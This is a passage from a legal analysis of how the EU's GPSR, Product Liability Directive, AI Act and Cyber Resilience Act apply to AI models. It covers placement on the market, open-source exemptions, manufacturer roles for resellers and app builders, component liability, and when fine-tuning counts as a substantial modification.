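The Commission's July 2026 guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) defines the unit placed on the market differently. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, software is placed on the market once, when the manufacturer has finished it and first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU. Later downloads of the same version count only as making it available. Variants with different components, configurations or functions are separate products. A later release of the same software is a new placement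 only if it is a substantial modification.

The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models define a single model even more broadly. Under them, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and nothing the same provider later does to the model, such as compressing it, creates a new one.

The choice can determine whether the new PLD applies, because the directive, as corrected in May 2026, covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 onwards. Suppose a developer uploads a model's weights on 1 November 2026, and a woman in Spain downloads them on 1 February 2027. On 1 March the developer adds a version compressed to 4 bits, and a man in Finland downloads it the same day.

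| If the unit is | The copy in Spain | The compressed copy in Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy | Placed in February 2027: new PLD | Placed in March 2027: new PLD |
| Each version or variant | Placed in November 2026: old directive | Placed in March 2027: new PLD, if compression makes it a separate variant |
| Each model | Placed in November 2026: old directive | Placed in November 2026: old directive |

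The old directive would protect the woman in Spain less reliably than the new PLD. Kiefer's *Software providers beware*, a lawyer's guide to the reform, notes that it was disputed whether software counted as a product under the old directive at all. Many other people would be in the same position. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. If the date that counts is when each version was placed on the market, rather than each copy, the new PLD does not apply to unmodified copies of any of these models, even copies that people download in 2035.

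The unit also affects how long protection lasts. Under the EU's PLD, the right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product was placed on the market. Someone who downloads a nine-year-old version would have one year of protection if the period ran from the first upload, and ten if it ran from the download.

The version is the most workable unit to count as placed on the market, and the CRA guidance is the only one of the three documents that directly addresses repeated downloads of one file. But that guidance is not binding and interprets a different law. The GPSR guidelines name apps and chatbots as products and make no exception for them from the rule about every specific unit. A court that wanted to protect injured people could also point out that old models gradually come under new rules, as old bear designs do, only if each copy counts as a unit.

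For a hosted model, the version has to mean the model that runs on the server. If a developer replaces the model behind its API with one from a new pre-training run, it has presumably placed a new product on the market, even if the address and price stay the same. A small adjustment does not have this effect. This fits the PLD's preamble, under which updates that fall short of a substantial modification do not restart the ten-year period.

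### What counts as a commercial activity?

The GPSR excludes medicines, food, live animals and antiques, among other things, but not open-source software. It also covers free products, so a developer who gives away a model that would otherwise be covered can avoid the regulation only by arguing that the model was not supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", a phrase the GPSR does not define.

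The Commission's Blue Guide interprets "commercial activity" as supply in a business-related context. Whether a supply qualifies depends on how regularly the supplier provides products, the nature of the products and the supplier's intentions. Occasional supply by charities or hobbyists is in principle excluded. The GPSR guidelines also exclude transactions purely between consumers.

The PLD is more explicit. Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software "developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial ...". Under recital 14, neither contributing to such software nor posting it on an open repository makes it available on the market, unless the posting is itself commercial. Supply by a non-profit organisation is in principle not commercial. Supply is commercial, however, if the user pays for the software or, in exchange for it, provides personal data that the supplier uses for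 anything beyond the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

Read literally, the "or" in Article 2(2) would exclude from the directive a program that volunteers wrote and a company then sold, because its development was not commercial. Recital 14 rules this out by applying the directive to any software supplied for a price. A company could try the reverse argument, that it developed a model at great expense as part of its business but supplied it outside any commercial activity. The wording permits this argument, so the main issue is whether the supply was commercial.

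### Open source under the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

The AI Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from only three duties: keeping technical documentation for the authorities, giving information to firms that build on the model, and appointing an authorised representative if the provider is outside the EU. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which are presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

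To qualify, the provider must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use, and must not monetise the model. Under the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, monetisation includes more than charging every user a price. A provider also monetises its model if it charges commercial users but gives academics free access, or if it offers the model only on its own website and shows advertisements there. Optional paid services and premium versions do not count as monetisation, as long as the open model remains freely usable. Transactions between microenterprises do not count either.

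Article 2(12) separately excludes finished AI systems from the Act if they are released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, fall under a ban or have a transparency duty. An open-source chatbot must therefore still tell people that it is AI.

Under the CRA, open-source software supplied free of charge is generally not on the market, but a legal person that provides sustained support for free software intended for commercial use may be an "open-source steward". According to *Cyber Resilience Act*, a guide by the Italian software firm noze, stewards must have a documented security policy, handle vulnerabilities and cooperate with authorities, but they face no administrative fines. Individual volunteers are outside the Act. The Act does not cover software that users only reach on a remote server, so stewardship can matter for downloadable weights but hardly for an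 API.

| | GPSR | PLD | AI Act (general-purpose models) | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special rule for open source | None | Excluded if outside a commercial activity | Three duties waived, except for models with systemic risk | Outside unless monetised; lighter duties for stewards |
| What the licence must allow | Irrelevant | Running, copying, distributing, studying, changing and improving | Access, use, modification and distribution | Free access, use, modification and redistribution |
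| Does collecting personal data count against the supplier? | Not stated | Yes, unless only for security, compatibility or interoperability | Yes, unless only for security | Yes, unless only for security, compatibility or interoperability |
| What still applies to a company's free open-source release | Everything, if commercial | Full liability, if commercial | Copyright policy and training-data summary | Steward duties, or full duties if monetised |

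The row on personal data is relevant to developers who make people fill in a form before downloading a model. If the developer asks for a name and an employer and passes the answers to its sales team, the supply is commercial under the PLD and counts as monetisation under the AI Act. But under the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, developers may check users' identity for safety reasons, provided that the check does not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin.

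### Giving weights away to win cloud customers

Many companies that publish weights also sell access to their models. They hope programmers will get to know the free model and some of their employers will later pay for the hosted one. The most important open question about free models is whether such a release is commercial, and there are good legal arguments on both sides.

The company would argue that nobody has to buy anything, since users can run the same file on a competitor's cloud or their own hardware, and the company may never earn money from it. The CRA guidance supports this view. As Orrick reports, software does not become commercial merely because users can buy support or consultancy separately. A free "community version" is also not placed on the market, even if its code is almost identical to that of a paid version.

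An injured person would start with recital 26 of the PLD, which gives products supplied in a sponsoring campaign as an example of free supply that still has "an economic or business character". Weights released free to advertise a cloud service are fairly similar. Under the CRA guidance, free software also counts as placed on the market if its supplier uses it to monetise other products or services.

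The AI Act's structure also implies that a company can give a model away and still act commercially. The Act regulates only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, yet it waives some duties for providers that release models as open source without monetising them. If free release were never commercial, those providers would have no duties to waive.

Much may depend on how closely the free file is tied to the paid service. Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* describes the relevant test in the CRA guidance as monetising services "through software". A model that works only with its developer's paid platform clearly meets this test. It is less obvious that developers sell anything through weights that any rival can host, since they gain publicity and reputation instead.

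For the PLD, the injured person has the better argument. The CRA's lenient treatment of community versions makes sense because a company that escapes the manufacturer's duties for its free version takes on those of a steward. The PLD has no stewards, so if the free release were not commercial, the developer would owe injured people nothing under the directive, although a firm that built the model into its own product could still be liable. The case for treating the release as commercial is even stronger under the GPSR, which has no special rule for open source. But Kiefer says the scope of the PLD's exemption is still under discussion, and a court could give more weight to recital 14's aim of not hampering innovation and research.

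### Are restricted licences open source?

Open-weight does not mean open-source. Some licences forbid commercial use, and others require large companies to ask for permission. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models list the restrictions that disqualify a licence under the AI Act:

- use only for research or non-commercial purposes
- a ban on passing on the model or its components
- an extra licence once the number of monthly users exceeds a threshold
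- a separate commercial licence for particular uses

A licence may require users to credit the developer and to pass the model on under the same terms. It may also restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and do not discriminate. The guidelines are not entirely consistent here, since they also say that the licence should allow use with no restrictions except those on attribution and distribution.

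The PLD and the CRA have no such allowance for safety clauses. Recital 14 of the PLD refers to licences that allow "anyone the freedom to run" the software, and the CRA's definition requires the licence to grant "all rights" needed for free use. A licence that prohibits use in weapons might therefore count as open source under the AI Act but not under the PLD or the CRA. That would be odd, because it would put a developer at a disadvantage for trying to prevent harm.

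Both definitions also require the source code to be openly shared, and it is unclear what the source code of a model is. If weights resemble a compiled program, the source is the training data and training code, which developers often do not publish. On this view, most open-weight models are not open source. The opposing view is that source code is whatever people need to change a program. People change models by training the weights further, so publishing the weights would be enough. Any developer who relies on the PLD's exclusion also concedes that weights are software, and so can no longer argue that they are mere information.

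The PLD, however, covers only products that someone has placed on the market or put into service, and both terms require a commercial activity. Whether it covers a model therefore depends on whether the model is supplied commercially, not on how restrictive its licence is. The licence may still help a court decide a borderline case, because the favourable presumptions about repositories and non-profit organisations apply only to open-source software. It matters much more under the AI Act, where a single clause about user numbers brings back all three waived duties.

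### The download and volunteer cases

If the Chinese developer's model in the download case is a general-purpose one, the developer placed it on the EU market by uploading it, according to the Commission's reading of the AI Act. The same is probably true under the PLD if the developer is a company with paid services to promote and weights count as software or as a component. It does not matter that the developer earned nothing from this download. A research institute that sells nothing would have a good chance of being excluded.

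The developer probably has no duties under the GPSR, because its page is not directed at consumers in any member state and the EU firm that downloaded the weights to build a chatbot is not a consumer. The firm's chatbot is on the EU market under all these laws as soon as the firm offers it to the public in the EU.

The hobbyist's free upload in the volunteer case is not a commercial activity, so the hobbyist has placed nothing on the market under the GPSR, the PLD or the AI Act, and the CRA does not cover individuals who give software away. This holds under any licence, even if some businesses download the model.

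The hobbyist could lose this protection without founding a company. Under the CRA guidance, a donation link does not make the supply commercial, even if the donations exceed the costs. But if only donors receive the newest version, the donation is in effect a price. Limiting the newest version to donors would probably also make the supply commercial under the PLD, and the hobbyist would then be liable without fault for a defect in the model.

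## Who is the manufacturer when a model is resold or built into another product?

The manufacturer has the heaviest duties under the EU's GPSR and is the first person an injured consumer can sue under the PLD. When a German firm sells a US developer's model under its own brand, both businesses could be the manufacturer. The GPSR puts the manufacturer's duties on the German firm, whose name is on the product, while the PLD makes the developer liable as well.

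### Branded mugs and three definitions

Under the GPSR, a manufacturer is a person or company that makes a product, or has it designed or made, and markets it under its own name or trademark. In an example from the European Commission's GPSR guidelines, a company that buys mugs from their producer, puts its logo on them and sells them to consumers becomes the manufacturer of the mugs.

The example doesn't fit the first part of the definition well, because the company bought finished mugs and may not have had anyone make them. Article 13(1) of the GPSR covers this case by treating anyone who places a product on the market under their own name or trademark as its manufacturer, with all the manufacturer's duties, even if they had no part in making it.

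The pottery that made the mugs does not market them under its own name, so it does not meet the second part of the definition of a manufacturer. As the EU regulation is worded, the pottery is at most a distributor of the branded mugs. Authorities can still trace it, because the brand owner must be able to name its suppliers for six years, including the suppliers of any software embedded in a product.

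The GPSR's definition of a manufacturer has two conditions that must both be met, but under the PLD meeting any one condition is enough. Article 4(10) covers anyone who develops, manufactures or produces a product, anyone who has it made, and anyone who presents themselves as its maker by putting their name on it. The pottery and the brand owner are therefore both manufacturers, and a customer scalded when a handle breaks off can sue either.

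According to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the AI Act's definition of a provider has the same two parts as the GPSR's definition of a manufacturer. But the Act's own-brand rule is much narrower. Under *Article 25*, a business that puts its name on a system already on the market becomes the provider only if the system is high-risk, and a contract may allocate the duties differently. The GPSR has no such exception for contracts.

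A firm that puts its logo on someone else's finished, low-risk chatbot is therefore a manufacturer under the GPSR but arguably not a provider under the AI Act. It is also a manufacturer under the PLD, which does not distinguish between levels of risk, as the Council of the EU notes in a comparison of the two laws.

### Three ways of reselling an API

Suppose an IT company in Lyon sells families subscriptions to a US developer's chatbot. The chatbot keeps the developer's name, and the company adds only billing and support. The developer is the manufacturer under both laws. The company is a distributor, or an importer if it brings the chatbot onto the EU market. A distributor does not have to analyse risks, but it must check that the product carries an identifier, the manufacturer's name and address, and any necessary safety instructions. It must not supply a product it has reason to believe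 is dangerous.

In the resale case, the German firm becomes the manufacturer under Article 13(1) of the GPSR because it puts its own brand on the chatbot. The developer is not a manufacturer of the branded chatbot under the GPSR, but it is under the PLD because it developed the software.

Some resellers add a line such as "powered by" and the developer's name. Such a line is unlikely to relieve the German firm of liability. In *Fennia v Philips* (2022), a case about a coffee machine that caught fire, the Court of Justice held that a company that had allowed its name to be put on the machine counted as a producer under the old liability directive, whether or not it presented itself as the maker in any other way. The new directive uses similar wording. The line also does not help under the GPSR if the firm still markets the chatbot under its own name.

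Most businesses do more than rename the model. A firm that makes a homework app might add a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before every conversation. It might also add retrieval, which searches a collection of textbooks and inserts relevant passages into the model's input, and tools, which let the model do things such as send a message to a parent. The firm has then made its own product, for which the model's developer supplies a component, and it meets both parts of the GPSR definition of a manufacturer without relying on the own-brand rule.

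If a publisher in Porto hires an agency to build the homework app and sells it under the publisher's own name, the publisher is the manufacturer under the GPSR because it had the app made. Under the PLD, the agency is also a manufacturer because it developed the software.

| | Developer's brand, nothing added | Reseller's brand, nothing added | App with its own prompt, retrieval or tools |
|---|---|---|---|
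| Manufacturer under the GPSR | Developer | Reseller | App firm |
| Manufacturer of the finished product under the PLD | Developer | Reseller and developer | App firm, and any agency that built the app |
| Provider of the AI system under the AI Act | Developer | Reseller if the system is high-risk and no contract provides otherwise; unclear in other cases | App firm |
| Remaining role | Reseller is distributor or importer | Developer supplies the reseller | Developer supplies a component |

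The table applies to apps that carry the app firm's own name. A reseller that keeps the developer's brand but adds a system prompt is harder to classify. If the prompt makes the chatbot more dangerous in a way the developer did not foresee, for example by telling it to discuss medicine doses freely, it could be a substantial modification, which could make the reseller a manufacturer. The next section covers further training, where the same issue is more difficult.

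### Documenting a model from the outside

As a manufacturer, the German firm must analyse the chatbot's risks and write technical documentation before the first sale. Under the Commission's guidelines, the file should list every risk the firm has identified, however small, and the measures taken against each one. The more complex the product, the more detailed the file should be. Versions of a product need separate documentation if their functions differ in ways that may affect safety, so a firm that runs its free and paid plans on different models probably needs two files.

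The German firm cannot examine the weights or the training data, but it can test how the chatbot behaves. The GPSR requires a description of the product's characteristics "relevant for assessing its safety", and most of these show in the chatbot's behaviour. The mug company can have a laboratory test a mug for lead without knowing the recipe for the glaze. Similarly, the German firm can pay testers to write to the chatbot as a thirteen-year-old, a person in crisis or a patient asking about pills. It can record the dangerous answers, add a filter or a warning, and test again.

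Testing a chatbot still differs from testing the mug in two ways. A laboratory can measure all the lead that a mug releases, but testers can try only a tiny share of the conversations that users might have. More seriously, the mug's glaze does not change after the test, whereas the developer can replace or adjust the model overnight, so that the firm's test results no longer apply to the current chatbot. The GPSR requires the manufacturer to keep its documentation up to date, and the guidelines list a change in a product's composition as an example of what the file should reflect. However, a reseller may not know that the model has changed. Running the same few hundred test questions every day would reveal large shifts in behaviour but could miss a rare and dangerous one.

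If the chatbot turns out to be dangerous, the firm must act immediately, inform consumers and notify the authorities. It cannot repair the model itself, but it can tighten its filters, switch to another model or stop selling the chatbot.

The GPSR requires manufacturers to tell the other businesses in the supply chain about safety problems they discover. For the branded chatbot, the manufacturer is the German firm. If the US developer learns from its own consumer app that the model encourages eating disorders, it has to warn the businesses in that app's supply chain. The GPSR's wording does not clearly entitle the German firm to the same warning, although it sells the same model.

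The GPSR does not relax these duties for a manufacturer that depends on a remote supplier. An authority could reasonably answer that the firm chose a supplier with the power to change the product, and could have chosen a different one. The rule is hard on a company with five employees, but it makes sense because the firm decides who the chatbot is for and how to advertise it, and can refuse to sell a model it does not understand.

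### What the developer has to hand over

The AI Act gives the reseller some help by requiring the provider of a general-purpose model to give information to businesses that intend to build the model into their AI systems (European Commission, *Article 53*). The information must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to comply with the Act, though the provider may protect its trade secrets.

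The minimum contents appear in the European Commission's *Annex XII*. They include:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it can be built into
- the acceptable use policy and the licence
- the architecture, the number of parameters, and the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the technical means needed for integration
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the developer selected it

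This list mostly covers what an engineer needs to connect the model. It omits a risk analysis, safety test results, accident records and advance notice of changes. The law firm CMS writes in *General-purpose AI models* that these duties are meant to enable safe integration, so a reseller could reasonably argue that a known tendency to give dangerous advice is one of the model's "limitations". But Article 53 refers to compliance with the AI Act, not the GPSR, so a developer could refuse to answer questions that the reseller asks only for its product safety file.

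The duty is also owed only to businesses that integrate the model into an AI system, which the IT company in Lyon does not do because it passes on a finished chatbot. Businesses that build on open-source models may receive nothing either, because the Act waives the duty for most such models.

Article 25(4) goes further, but only for high-risk systems. The provider of such a system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added suppliers of AI models to this provision. During the negotiations, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported a provisional agreement to extend the duties to providers of general-purpose models and to penalise breaches. The final text does both, with fines of up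 to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Article 25(4)'s exception for open-source suppliers does not cover general-purpose models. A developer that posts such a model's weights on a hub would therefore need a written agreement with every firm that builds a high-risk system on them, including firms it does not know about. The regulation does not specify how this should work. A licence with standard documentation attached may be the only practical way to meet this requirement.

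The Omnibus also rewrote Article 25(2), which applies when someone else takes over as provider of a high-risk system, for instance by rebranding it. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and "failure modes", and give access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

The German firm would need disclosure of failure modes and access for testing for its GPSR file, but Article 25 does not entitle it to them because its chatbot is not high-risk. An exam-grading tool built on the same API would probably count as high-risk, since the Act lists systems that evaluate learning outcomes. Even its maker has to wait until December 2027, because the Omnibus postponed Article 25 along with other high-risk rules.

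### What API contracts add

A reseller that has no legal right to information depends on its contract. The standard business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic used in 2025 put most of the responsibility on the customer, who must evaluate whether the model's outputs suit its purpose, with human review where appropriate. The developer disclaims most warranties and generally limits its liability to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. A small reseller facing a claim for a serious injury might therefore recover no more than a few thousand euros from the developer.

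Both developers also offered fixed, dated versions of their models and announced in advance when they would retire a version. A reseller that chooses a fixed version largely avoids sudden changes to the model, although the developer may still alter the filters around it. When the developer retires that version, the reseller has to test the replacement and update the file. Choosing a fixed version is the easiest precaution an own-brand reseller can take, and a firm that didn't take it would struggle to blame the developer for an unexpected change.

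Contract terms do not change the reseller's duties to the authorities, because the GPSR assigns these by role. Article 15 of the PLD also prevents contracts from limiting or excluding liability to an injured person, so the developer's liability cap applies only between the two businesses. Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime*, a law firm's overview, advises companies to review their contracts so that they apportion the increased risk properly. A large bank may be able to negotiate for test results and notice of changes, but a small company that accepts standard terms online usually cannot.

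### When is the developer liable for a component?

When an app firm builds a model into its own product, the model developer's liability depends mainly on Article 8(1)(b) of the EU's Product Liability Directive (PLD). Under that article, the maker of a defective component is liable if the component was integrated into or inter-connected with the product "within the manufacturer's control" and made the product defective.

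A model on a remote server can be a component of an app, as weights built into the app can, because it is an intangible item connected to the app. It may also count as a related service, since a companion app cannot reply to users when its model is offline.

In the phrase "manufacturer's control", the manufacturer is the maker of the finished product, here the app firm, not the developer of the model. A component is within the app firm's control if the firm integrates it, or authorises or consents to someone else doing so. In an ordinary API arrangement, the app firm itself connects the model, so the model is within its control.

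The manufacturer's consent matters for apps that let users connect a model of their choice. Under recital 18 of the European Union's directive, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or not prohibiting a component. If a user connects an unknown model to a note-taking app and the model gives harmful advice, the app firm is probably not liable for that model. The model's developer is not liable under Article 8(1)(b) either, but might be liable as the manufacturer of a product in its own right. The outcome changes if the app firm presents the model as part of its app, because recital 18 treats this as consent.

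The same concept of control can make the app firm liable without fault for the developer's overnight changes, even if the firm did not know about them. The firm is liable for damage caused by any defective component within its control. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. Article 11(2) removes this defence where the defect comes from a related service or a software update within the manufacturer's control, and control includes authorising a third party to supply updates. A firm that has accepted terms allowing the developer to update the model has probably authorised those updates and so lost the defence for defects they cause.

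Under Article 11(1)(f), a developer whose model is a defective component is not liable if it proves that the defect in the finished product is attributable to that product's design or to instructions from the product's manufacturer.

Suppose a companion app built on a hosted model encourages a user to stop eating, and the user needs hospital treatment. If the app's system prompt instructs the model never to contradict the user, the model's developer will blame the app's design. The parties could test this defence by running the same conversation without the prompt. The defence looks weak if the model still encourages the user to stop eating. It looks strong if the model recommends a doctor instead, although the injured person could reply that one line of instructions should not be enough to disable a model's safeguards. A single run would prove little because language models give varying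 answers, and the parties can run the test only if the version of the model used at the time still exists.

The developer of a general-purpose model can also argue that its component was not defective, since nobody can design a model to be safe in every app. This argument is more convincing for an unusual use than for a chatbot, because a chatbot is the most foreseeable product to build from a language model.

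Under recital 15, if a company builds a volunteer's free open-source software into a commercial product, the company can be liable for defects in that software but the volunteer cannot. A firm that builds its app on the hobbyist's variant from the volunteer case therefore has no upstream manufacturer to share liability with for defects in the hobbyist's own work.

### Google in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

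No European court has yet applied these component rules to a language model. The nearest comparison is a US lawsuit brought by Megan Garcia, whose fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google, where both founders had previously worked on language models.

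Google argued that it had not made or distributed the app. Garcia's complaint alleged that the underlying model originated at Google and that Google had substantially participated in integrating it into the app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let the claim against Google as a component-part manufacturer proceed. Conway also treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas and expressions in the conversations. That distinction resembles the one the Court of Justice drew in *Krone* between a newspaper and the advice printed in it.

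At this stage of a US case, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. Conway therefore did not find that Google had supplied a component or that the model was defective. In January 2026 Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so the claim against Google never went to trial.

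Garcia relied on Google's alleged participation in the integration. A similar claim under the PLD would be simpler in this respect, because Article 8(1)(b) does not require the component maker to have taken part, as long as the app firm integrated the component or agreed to its integration. A European claimant would still have to show that Google manufactured the model in the app. Showing that Google had employed the founders or invested in their company would not be enough.

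## When does fine-tuning make someone a new manufacturer?

A firm that fine-tunes a model takes on the manufacturer's duties under EU product law if the change counts as a "substantial modification". Under the GPSR and the PLD, the test is mainly whether the change makes the product more dangerous, while under the guidance on general-purpose models that accompanies the AI Act, it is mainly how much computing power the change took. A fine-tune that took little computing power can therefore still be a substantial modification under the GPSR and the PLD.

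A firm that sells the modified model under its own name is a manufacturer whether or not the modification is substantial. Substantial modification matters most as a concept when the original name stays on the product, and it also affects how a modifier can defend itself in court. For example, a company in Aarhus might download a developer's consumer chatbot, train it further on posts from fitness forums so that it talks like a personal trainer, and supply it to gym members under the developer's name.

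### The GPSR's four conditions

Article 13(3) of the EU's GPSR covers modifications "by physical or digital means", which includes further training. A modification is substantial only if it meets four conditions.

Fine-tuning can make someone a new manufacturer only if it affects the product's safety. Training a chatbot to use metric units probably doesn't affect safety, but training it on posts that praise extreme fasting does.

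The modification must also change the product in a way that the developer did not foresee in the initial risk assessment. If the developer had analysed what could go wrong when someone turns the chatbot into a fitness coach, the Aarhus company could argue that the developer had foreseen the change. A developer that never had duties under the GPSR may not have written a risk assessment, in which case every change presumably counts as unforeseen.

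The modification must also change the nature of the hazard, create a new hazard or increase the level of risk. A fine-tune that only makes the chatbot more careful affects safety but does not meet this condition. The article sets no minimum increase in risk, and improvements do not offset new dangers. If the company's training stops bad advice about painkillers but introduces bad advice about fasting, it has created a new hazard, even if the chatbot is safer overall.

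Finally, the condition on who made the change exempts changes that consumers make, or have someone else make, for their own use. A person who fine-tunes a model on their own diaries does not become a manufacturer. Read literally, the condition also exempts a computer shop that does the fine-tuning at that person's request, but the shop would lose the exemption if it supplied the same fine-tuned model to other customers.

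### Which part of a neural network has changed?

Under Article 13(2), the modifier normally has the manufacturer's duties only for the part that the change affected, but if the change affects safety, the duties cover the whole product. On a strict reading, the limit to one part is almost meaningless, because a change that does not affect safety is not a substantial modification.

According to the European Commission's GPSR guidelines, the modifier's duties cover only the modified part as long as the change does not affect the product as a whole. The modifier does not have to repeat tests or write new documentation for unaffected aspects, but must show that the rest of the product is unaffected.

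A bicycle shop that fits a different saddle can show that the brakes are the same as before. A neural network has no such boundaries between parts. Ordinary fine-tuning slightly adjusts most or all of the weights, and each weight contributes to many different answers. Some firms instead train a small add-on file and leave the original weights unchanged. The add-on is separate in that it can be deleted, but the software combines it with the original weights to produce every answer.

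Sun and colleagues note that it can also be unclear whether a modification changes the model or another component of the system. A new output filter is easier to classify, because the modifier can prove that the weights are unchanged.

It is more useful to define a part by behaviour, such as the chatbot's answers about medicines. The Aarhus company could put several thousand questions to the original and the fine-tuned chatbot and compare the answers. If only the answers about exercise and diet differ, it has some evidence that the rest is unaffected. But no test set covers every conversation. Since the modifier has to prove how far the effects of its change extend, a firm that retrains the weights should assume its duties cover the whole product.

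### The liability test and the modifier's defence

Under Article 4(18) of the EU's Product Liability Directive (PLD), a modification is substantial if it counts as substantial under product safety rules. Where those rules set no threshold, the modification must meet two conditions. It must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. It must also change the nature of the hazard, create a new hazard or increase the risk.

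For a consumer chatbot, the relevant safety rule is Article 13 of the GPSR. On the literal reading of the GPSR, the AI Act's disclosure duty would displace that article. The directive's own test would then apply, and it would lead to the same result for most fine-tunes that make a chatbot more dangerous.

Article 8(2) of the PLD adds two requirements. The modification must have taken place outside the original manufacturer's control, and the modifier must then make the product available on the market or put it into service. A modifier who meets them is liable as a manufacturer. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025) notes that a substantial modification also restarts the period after which claims expire.

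Under Article 11(1)(g), such a modifier is not liable if it proves that the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. Suppose the fitness chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a supplement and a gym member falls ill. The Aarhus company could run the same conversation 1,000 times on both the original model and the fine-tuned version. If the original gives the dangerous answer 40 times and the fine-tuned version 42 times, the company probably inherited the defect. If the counts are 2 and 90, the fine-tuning is the likely cause.

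Hacker and Holweg would allocate liability by the same kind of comparison. Only the modifier would be liable if the unmodified model does not produce the harmful output at a statistically significant rate. The original provider would be liable if it does, and both would be liable if both contributed.

It makes more sense to treat an inherited behaviour as an unaffected part under Article 11(1)(g), although the comparison does not fit the wording perfectly. An injured person could argue that the company's training changed every weight in the model and so left no part of it unaffected. But the defence could then hardly ever help anyone who fine-tunes a model in the ordinary way, even though the directive expressly covers software.

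The defence is available only to someone who counts as a manufacturer because of a modification. A firm that develops its own product around a model is a manufacturer in its own right and is liable for defective components it integrated, including defects that were in the weights from the start. Defendants will therefore prefer to argue that they modified an existing product, while injured people will prefer to argue that the defendant developed a new one. The directive does not define the boundary between modifying a product and developing a new one.

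### High-risk systems and the one-third rule

The AI Act has its own definition of substantial modification for high-risk AI systems, in Article 3(23). The change must be one that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also affect compliance with those requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. Under Article 25, whoever makes such a change becomes the system's provider. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (2026) compares this definition with the one in the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), under which a change is substantial if it affects compliance with the cybersecurity requirements or alters the intended purpose.

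A business can also become the provider of a high-risk system without training a model, by changing the system's purpose. In an example from Hacker and Holweg, a personnel department does so by using ChatGPT for the initial screening of a few job candidates. The high-risk rules apply from December 2027 at the earliest. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that systems already in service by the relevant date come under these rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so a major fine-tune could also bring an old system under them.

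The rule is different for general-purpose models. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act does not settle who is responsible for compliance after someone modifies such a model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

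The Commission chose a relative threshold because the computation needed to train a model on a given amount of data grows with the model's size. A fixed threshold would therefore cover modifiers of large models more easily than modifiers of small ones. The Commission expects a change above the threshold to involve a lot of new data, which matters for the duties on copyright. It also accepts that few modifications meet the criterion today, and its *General FAQ* refers to "exceptional circumstances".

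A modifier who meets the criterion has to document only the modification and the data used for it. If the original model carried systemic risk, the modifier must also assess and reduce that risk.

| Law | When a change is large enough | Result for the modifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPSR | It affects safety in an unforeseen way, adds or increases a hazard, and is not for a consumer's own use | Manufacturer's duties for the affected part or the whole product |
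| PLD | Safety law treats it as substantial, or it meets the directive's own hazard test; it also took place outside the manufacturer's control | Liability as a manufacturer, except for defects in unaffected parts |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The conformity assessment did not foresee it, and it affects compliance or the intended purpose | Provider of the system |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | It significantly changes generality, capabilities or systemic risk, as indicated by more than a third of the original computation | Provider of the modified model, with duties limited to the modification |
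| CRA | It affects cybersecurity compliance or the intended purpose | Manufacturer's duties |

The one-third rule and the PLD's own test both trace back to a sentence in the Blue Guide, under which important changes to a product's "original performance, purpose or type" may make it a new product. The Commission relies on that sentence for the one-third rule, while the PLD uses the same phrase but adds a condition about hazards.

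The Commission has said its approach may change as the technology develops. Mayer Brown describes 2026 guidelines on general-purpose models but gives two different dates for them. Its summary repeats the figure of 10²³ operations for when a model counts as general-purpose and mentions no new threshold for modifiers.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has also published newer answers to common questions. The CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* summarizes them as saying that obligations may shift depending on how much a model is modified and on operational control over the resulting system. A test based on control could apply to firms that use very little computing power, but the summary gives no figure or example.

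### A worked example

Suppose the Chinese developer's model in the fine-tuning case has 70 billion parameters, and the developer trained it on 7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A standard estimate is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token: two to compute the model's prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The original training then took

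6 × 70 billion × 7 trillion ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations.

The Dutch firm fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens of conversation, about as much text as eighty novels. That takes

6 × 70 billion × 10 million ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations,

or 0.00014% of the original training. To exceed one third, the firm would need more than 2.3 trillion tokens, over 230,000 times as many as it used.

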